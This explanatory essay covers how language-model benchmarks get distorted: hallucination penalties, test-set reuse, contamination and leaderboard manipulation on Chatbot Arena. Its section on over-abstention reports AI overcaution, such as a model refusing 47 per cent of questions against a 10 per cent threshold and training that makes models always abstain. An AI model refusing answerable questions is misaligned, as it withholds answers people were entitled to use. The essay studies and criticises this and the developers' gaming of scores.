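Much of Google's improvement seems to come from abstaining. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply about 59 right answers and five wrong ones. The two models faced somewhat different questions, but that could hardly account for a drop from 40 to five. It is unknown whether Google was responding to the benchmark.

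Adoption has been partial. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to the absence of hallucination. The smaller weight is still enough to discourage wild guessing. A model with 60 right answers, five wrong ones and 35 abstentions earns 6 + 4.4 = 10.4 index points. If it guessed at the remaining 35 and got seven right, its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent and it would earn only 6.7. But another 10 per cent of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where only right answers count.

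Google's FACTS benchmark takes a milder approach, reporting both a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5, which declined 13 per cent of the questions, scored 55.7 per cent overall and 64.3 per cent on those it attempted. Accuracy on attempted questions is a weak target, because a model could reach 100 per cent by answering only one easy question.

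These are all useful additions, but Kalai and colleagues wanted to change how the established benchmarks are scored, because a few tests that penalize guessing may not outweigh the many that reward it.

### Choosing the threshold

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If a benchmark uses one fixed penalty, its designers' choice of value can decide which model ranks first.

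Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 68 per cent, so its score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. It beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to about 59 with no penalty for wrong answers, but loses by 46 to 54 with the official penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 2 against Gemini's 45 if neither model changed its answers. The order flips at a confidence threshold of roughly 0.35, and buyers cannot determine from the data whether their own threshold is above or below that.

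Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question and testing each model at several penalties. A model that adjusted well could then come first at every penalty, and the choice of penalties would matter less. They admit that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something, so good behaviour under a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary use.

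It is also unclear whether models can follow such a rule. The four models in the *Nature* study mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept giving wrong answers when the stated penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for a correct answer.

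Smaller models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold had very little effect.

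One way to avoid this is to have a separate rule, rather than the model, decide when to withhold an answer. Moon estimated the probability that each answer was right from the model's own assessment, corrected using questions with known answers. The rule then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. This did better than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when the correction came from a different set of questions, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75.

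### Models that abstain too much

A penalty can also make a model abstain too often. In the example with 100 questions and a penalty of 3, a useless system that refused every question would score 0, beating the guesser's −20. It is even easier to get a good hallucination rate by abstaining. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate because it gave wrong answers to only 1 per cent of the questions it did not get right. The net score handles this better, because a model that abstains on everything scores zero and can improve only by answering correctly.

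Models do sometimes abstain too often. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions even though its instructions set the threshold at only 10 per cent. Another study Moon cites found that training a model with the option to abstain can make it always abstain.

Fewer wrong answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has become more reliable. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes checking this directly by asking the model for its best guess whenever it abstains. If most of these guesses are wrong, the model was right to abstain, but if many are right, it was withholding answers that people could have used.

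### False answers that remain

Penalties can change whether a model answers, but they do not give it knowledge it lacks. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

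Later training can teach a model to abstain in such cases, so Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A database that returned known answers, and "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. But to abstain at the right time, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule does not provide one. A model that has picked up a popular misconception from its training text and is 95 per cent confident in it will still answer at a threshold of 0.9.

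Other errors come from how a model works. Language models process text in chunks instead of letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. Models also make errors on unfamiliar kinds of questions and on problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

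A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the grader detects them. Language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a wrong guess can still earn the point.

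## Test sets that were reused for years

For most of the 2010s, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two public tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and competed fiercely over the scores. In 2019 a team built new versions of both tests. Every model scored lower on them, but the order of the models hardly changed. The old scores were still useful for ranking models, whereas Goodhart's law would predict that they soon stopped meaning much. This is the strongest evidence against general pessimism about benchmarks, although it is weaker evidence about language models.

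### Why reuse should spoil a test

If researchers finish their models before they see any scores, one test can serve a huge number of models. For k models and n test examples, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 examples and a million models, there is at most a 3 per cent chance that any score is off by more than 3 percentage points.

This guarantee fails once people use earlier scores to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that score at least 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages to score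 about 61 per cent. The best single list would score about 53 per cent. On new questions, the vote would get 50 per cent.

A researcher who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score is unintentionally fitting the system to the test's answers. Keeping the answers secret does not fully prevent this, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

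### New tests for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new tests the same way as the old ones, taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, the team paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given class. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

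Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on a new one for ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
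| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place to a model that had been fourth, but both scored 72.2 per cent on the new test.

The drops were too large to be chance, which would account for a point or so. They could have come from overfitting to the old images or from some difference between the old and new ones. Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting were the cause, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead the gains grew. On CIFAR-10, the results closely followed the line

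new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

Two models that scored 90 and 95 per cent on the old test would score about 79 and 88 on the new one. On ImageNet, each one-point difference on the old test corresponded to a difference of 1.11 points on the new one.

The more likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels. When they chose the photographs that workers had most often matched to the class, models scored 2 points higher on average than on the original test. When they chose photographs that workers had matched to the class as often as the original images, models scored 12 points lower.

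They also give a simple model of how harder images could lower every score without changing the order:

accuracy = Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(variance of difficulty + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the average difficulty is 0 and its variance is 1, models with skills of 2 and 1.5 score 92 and 86 per cent. Raising the average difficulty to 0.5 lowers these scores to 86 and 76 per cent. The better model stays ahead, and its lead grows.

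This also slightly weakens the case against overfitting. Harder images would widen the gaps between good models anyway, so they could mask a small amount of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It randomly divides each competition's test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but see their scores on the private part only at the end. Since both parts come from the same data, a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

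Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the public score was sometimes too high, but usually by less than 1 percentage point. One competition received more than 35,000 submissions without a large gap between the two scores.

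Five of the 34 competitions had bigger gaps, but each had an unusual test set. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had roughly 100 to 200 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

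*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, and concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But these are the worst cases, so they do not contradict the finding that most competitions had small gaps.

The Kaggle study found that reuse alone did little damage, while the ImageNet rebuild found that even a careful copy of a test can change every score by more than ten points. A score of 83 per cent on ImageNet therefore poorly predicts a model's accuracy on other photographs, but a model with a clear lead over another on ImageNet usually leads on other photographs too. Small leads are less reliable. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because chance alone can reorder contestants when many have nearly equal scores.

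### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to stop contestants from learning too much from a leaderboard. It works as follows.

1. The organiser sets a margin, for example 1 percentage point.
2. A team submits its answers, and the organiser scores them without revealing the result.
3. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the organiser releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. It becomes the new best.
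4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the previous best again.

If a team's best score is 80 and its next three submissions score 80.6, 79.1 and 81.4, the team sees 80, 80 and 81. It can't tell that the first submission scored slightly higher than the second, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck.

If the Ladder's margin is 1 point, a team can see at most about 100 new scores, however often it submits. This limit defeats the majority-vote attack, which depends on knowing which random lists scored above 50 per cent. A random list now has to beat the best one so far to get a new score, and each success makes the next less likely, so the attacker finds only a few lists worth combining.

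The proof uses the same idea. A team can base its next submission only on the organiser's feedback. The Ladder reveals so little that relatively few sequences of feedback are possible, so a team could end up submitting relatively few models. The formula for models chosen in advance then applies to all of them at once. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises Blum and Hardt's limit on the error by only about a quarter, whereas the error an attacker can create on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold.

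Choosing a good margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition. It changed the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the trial shows only that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting is low. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the method can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small.

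Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow a version of the Ladder without knowing it. If they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the small differences that lead to overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers another explanation. ImageNet models agree in their predictions much more than their accuracy alone would imply, and when two models make the same mistakes, chance has little effect on which one scores higher.

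These protections may be weaker today. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites evidence that automated searches, which use earlier results to choose the next settings to try, can substantially overfit the data they are scored on. Modern leaderboards also report many scores for each model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a leaderboard tracks the best result under every weighting of several criteria, the test set size needed to keep it accurate can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, richer feedback more often produced a winner that did not come first on held-out questions.

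### A new school mathematics test

Language models also face the problem of contamination, which the ImageNet researchers mostly did not. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked how much this mattered for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems released by OpenAI in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

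They tried hard to make the two tests equally difficult. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

Some later models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

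*Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that such a drop could also mean the new problems were harder in some way nobody had checked. But a harder test should lower the scores of similarly able models by similar amounts, and models with similar GSM8K scores had very different drops. Memorisation, or training too closely on GSM8K's style, therefore better explains at least some of the drop.

Even the models with inflated scores could do mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The effect on rankings is more worrying, because if one model falls from 78 to 70 per cent and another stays at 72, their order reverses. Zhang, Da and colleagues found large drops among several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and attributed them to Goodhart's law.

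### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage without training on any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because the best-known tests are multiple-choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading when some developers do it more than others.

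They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To separate the effect of a model's date from the amount of computation used to train it, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computation, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

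Their remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. They trained all 56 models further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead then fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that newer models led on MMLU because they had memorised its questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead on either test in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

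Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on 88 per cent of pairs on average, up from 76 per cent. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement probably reflects large models beating much smaller ones. It is less clear how well the method would rank models that perform similarly.

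Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested the idea independently and found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice material. They therefore replaced the practice material with two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first round uses one question with a known answer. The second uses the test questions without their answers and rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. When they trained on half of a test and scored the other half, the results were nearly the same, so the method does not seem to overfit.

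Before this preparation, versions of a mathematics model with extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although one version trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage.

Equal preparation is most useful for someone choosing a model to train further. Someone who will use a model without further training has good reason to care about its unadjusted score. The method also requires a model that outsiders can train, which excludes many leading commercial systems.

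### Fresh questions for language models

Other researchers have checked rankings with new or reworded questions. *YourBench* (2025) used software to write new questions from Wikipedia articles on seven MMLU subjects. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score. This result is based on only seven data points, and for individual subjects the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.30. A ranking based on average scores may therefore be a poor guide to which model is best at law or chemistry.

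*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded existing test questions and also found that accuracy changed more than the models' ranking did. But new questions are useful only if they separate good models from bad ones. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), one language model wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100 per cent.

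Rankings also fail if somebody cheats outright. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained small, outdated models directly on a public benchmark's questions. The models scored high on it but could not apply what they had learned to other questions.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the work on equal preparation, has made the fullest case for benchmarks. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the usual criticisms, including Goodhart's law. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts them all and asks why benchmarks still drove so much progress. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the statistical rules for using test sets and got good results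 anyway.

Hardt answers that a benchmark is useful for ranking models, not for the scores it gives them. His best example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A research team that chose its methods by their ImageNet rank would therefore have chosen well for very different images.

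This is compatible with much of what Thomas and Uminsky argue. Researchers can use a ranking to choose which method to develop, but a hospital that wants to use a system needs to know how often it will be wrong, which its rank does not measure. ImageNet's researchers also had little reason to falsify results the way some teachers did, since others could download the models and test them.

Hardt thinks the field was mostly lucky, and he does not claim that the old stability will last. He sees unequal preparation as a threat to rankings of language models, and he is also concerned about leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A is first, with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the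 first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's is still 1.67, so B takes first place although neither model has changed.

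## Chatbot Arena and the choice of which results to publish

A leaderboard can avoid reusing a test set by having no fixed questions. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as an academic project, has its users write the questions and judge the answers. New questions arrive every day, so a developer cannot simply memorise them. But a developer can report selectively by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In 2025 this practice led to a public dispute about whether to trust the rankings. The organisation behind the site later renamed itself LMArena, and is now called Arena.

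### How votes become scores

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The Arena calls each comparison a battle. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. On the Arena's scale, if A and B are the scores of two models,

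P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)).

The Arena's software computes the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that a tie counts as half a win for each side. A lead of 100 points over another model means winning 64 per cent of battles against it, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51 per cent.

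The method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76 per cent of the time. This works only if one number can describe a model's strength whatever people ask. If C is better than A at Russian and users start to write more in Russian, ratings based on earlier battles will overstate A's chance of beating C.

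### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the Arena, but it was not the Maverick model that people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the downloadable version did significantly worse and that Meta acknowledged having optimised the experimental one for the benchmark.

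In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun may not be a fully reliable source, since he was leaving on poor terms and had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, but his account fits what Meta had already acknowledged.

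The experimental version's score may have accurately reflected how people voted, but readers took it as evidence about the model they could download, a mistake that better vote counting would not have prevented.

### Private tests

The most detailed criticism of the Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at a company that competes on it. The paper combines records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It cites Thomas and Uminsky on the risk that developers who rely on one leaderboard will pursue a higher score instead of real progress.

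The team looked for models being tested anonymously by collecting about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic labs and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong maker. The period also fell just before the Llama 4 release, so other companies may have tested as heavily at other times.

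The Arena was defending its own product, and the lead authors work for Cohere, which enters its own language models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and write that the study began after one of their models seemed to get few battles. Other co-authors came from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

Singh and colleagues describe the private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few providers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. The rule on anonymous tests was public, since Willison (2024) quoted it that April. But the quoted passage does not mention testing several variants at once, so a small lab could easily have missed that this was allowed. LMArena promised in its reply to state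 it explicitly in future.

LMArena adds that large labs submit more models because they develop more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all of which they had entered for their study.

### What the best of many is worth

Suppose a provider enters several identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. Any differences between their scores are due to chance. If the errors are independent and normal, the best of 10 scores exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average, the best of 27 by about 2.0 and the best of 50 by about 2.25.

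To turn this into points, one needs the standard error. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established scores, it is roughly

347 / √(number of votes),

or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
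| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and calls such boosts minimal. They are minimal as a measure of quality, since a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6 per cent of battles, but they can matter a good deal for rank. In the last full week of November 2026, 11 points separated third place from tenth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site.

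Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, to the live site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not really differ. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. But a provider allowed to keep the higher score still gains points on average without improving its model, and LMArena's objection does not answer that complaint.

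Fresh votes remove this bias. Suppose a provider tests 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and picks the highest-scoring copy, which got 1,213 from 3,000 votes. The extra 13 points were luck, so the copy will average 1,200 in later votes. If the Arena pools old and new votes, the score falls to about 1,206 after 3,000 fresh votes and 1,201 after 27,000. If it discards the old votes, the bias disappears immediately.

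Variants usually differ in strength as well as luck, though. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with different strengths. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the text. These figures cannot both be right, since testing more variants should raise the best score. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the scores, and the second implies about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the discrepancy shows how much the estimated gain depends on that choice.

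A second, more informative experiment on the live site tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

New votes remove only the part of a variant's lead that came from chance. Suppose the true Arena scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each test has a standard error of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the highest is about 45 points above the average. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, four-fifths of that lead, or about 36 points, is real and will remain however many people vote.

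LMArena concludes that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best one. This is true if "better" means that Arena voters like the model more. They may like it for its usefulness, but also for its tone or layout. A developer who tunes a model to please voters raises its true Arena score, so the gain will remain as more votes come in. Choosing the top scorer from many variants can also favor models that please voters, even if no one intends it.

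### Who gets the data

Providers also learn from users' prompts. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt users send to that model. A provider whose model runs on someone else's servers can usually request only 20 per cent of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 per cent.

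LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, and that the lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The two sides mostly disagree about definitions, since Singh and colleagues list such models separately, at 29.7 per cent, and including them brings their total for open models to 38.6 per cent.

They also found large differences in how often models appeared. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That aim is reasonable, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data.

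To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. Each version and a small Llama model then answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, and a language model compared each version's answers with the Llama model's.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
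|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a different test, with fixed questions and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6 per cent with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained on Arena data, especially since automatic judges have their own biases. The experiment does not show how many points training on Arena data would add on the Arena itself.

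Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without scoring higher on it. Their evidence on repeated prompts is more direct. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has a small share of the next month's, and a good idea of what the others will be like.

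### Models that leave

The Arena regularly retires models. It officially listed only 47 of the 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 88 to 89 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

Retiring models can distort the scores because users' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, and its old battles continue to affect its opponents' scores. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues retired one model halfway through, just as the tasks changed, and the final order of all four was different. They chose the win rates, so the simulation shows only that the problem can occur.

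*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also found that removing an influential model from the data can change the rankings of many others. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and now keeps a public list of them.

### When two votes decide first place

Even without manipulation, a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores exactly.

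In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. Changing the leader on MT-Bench required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully written questions may explain why its rankings are more robust.

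These are the worst possible votes to lose. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. When they counted a change only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped, it took about 13 times as many altered votes on average. Basketball results were almost as fragile as the Arena's, with 17 games out of 109,892 deciding the top team. First place therefore means little when two competitors are nearly tied.

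Scores at the top of the leaderboard are often close. In the November 2026 standings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points (±10), ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 (±5). The leader was only 26 points ahead of the model in tenth place, which corresponds to winning 54 per cent of battles between them.

### Rigging the vote

Near ties also make cheating easier. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to study what an unscrupulous provider could do. It considers casting dishonest votes, choosing questions that suit one model, and entering extra models only to change the order of the others.

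The last one works because a model's score depends on its results against every other model. Suppose B beats A in 55 per cent of their battles, so B ranks first. A third model joins, and loses to A 90 per cent of the time but to B only 60 per cent. If all pairs meet equally often, A now wins 67.5 per cent of its battles and B wins 57.5 per cent. A takes first place although it still usually loses to B. Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, which the Bradley-Terry model implicitly follows. The Borda count is an election method that rewards candidates for every rival they beat.

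In their simulations, dishonest votes moved a model up by as many as 20 places, and well-chosen questions or extra models moved one up by as many as 15. Combining extra models with chosen questions raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten. These are maximum effects, and some attacks added votes equal to 10 per cent of the total. Gains of two or three places often required adding less than 2 per cent.

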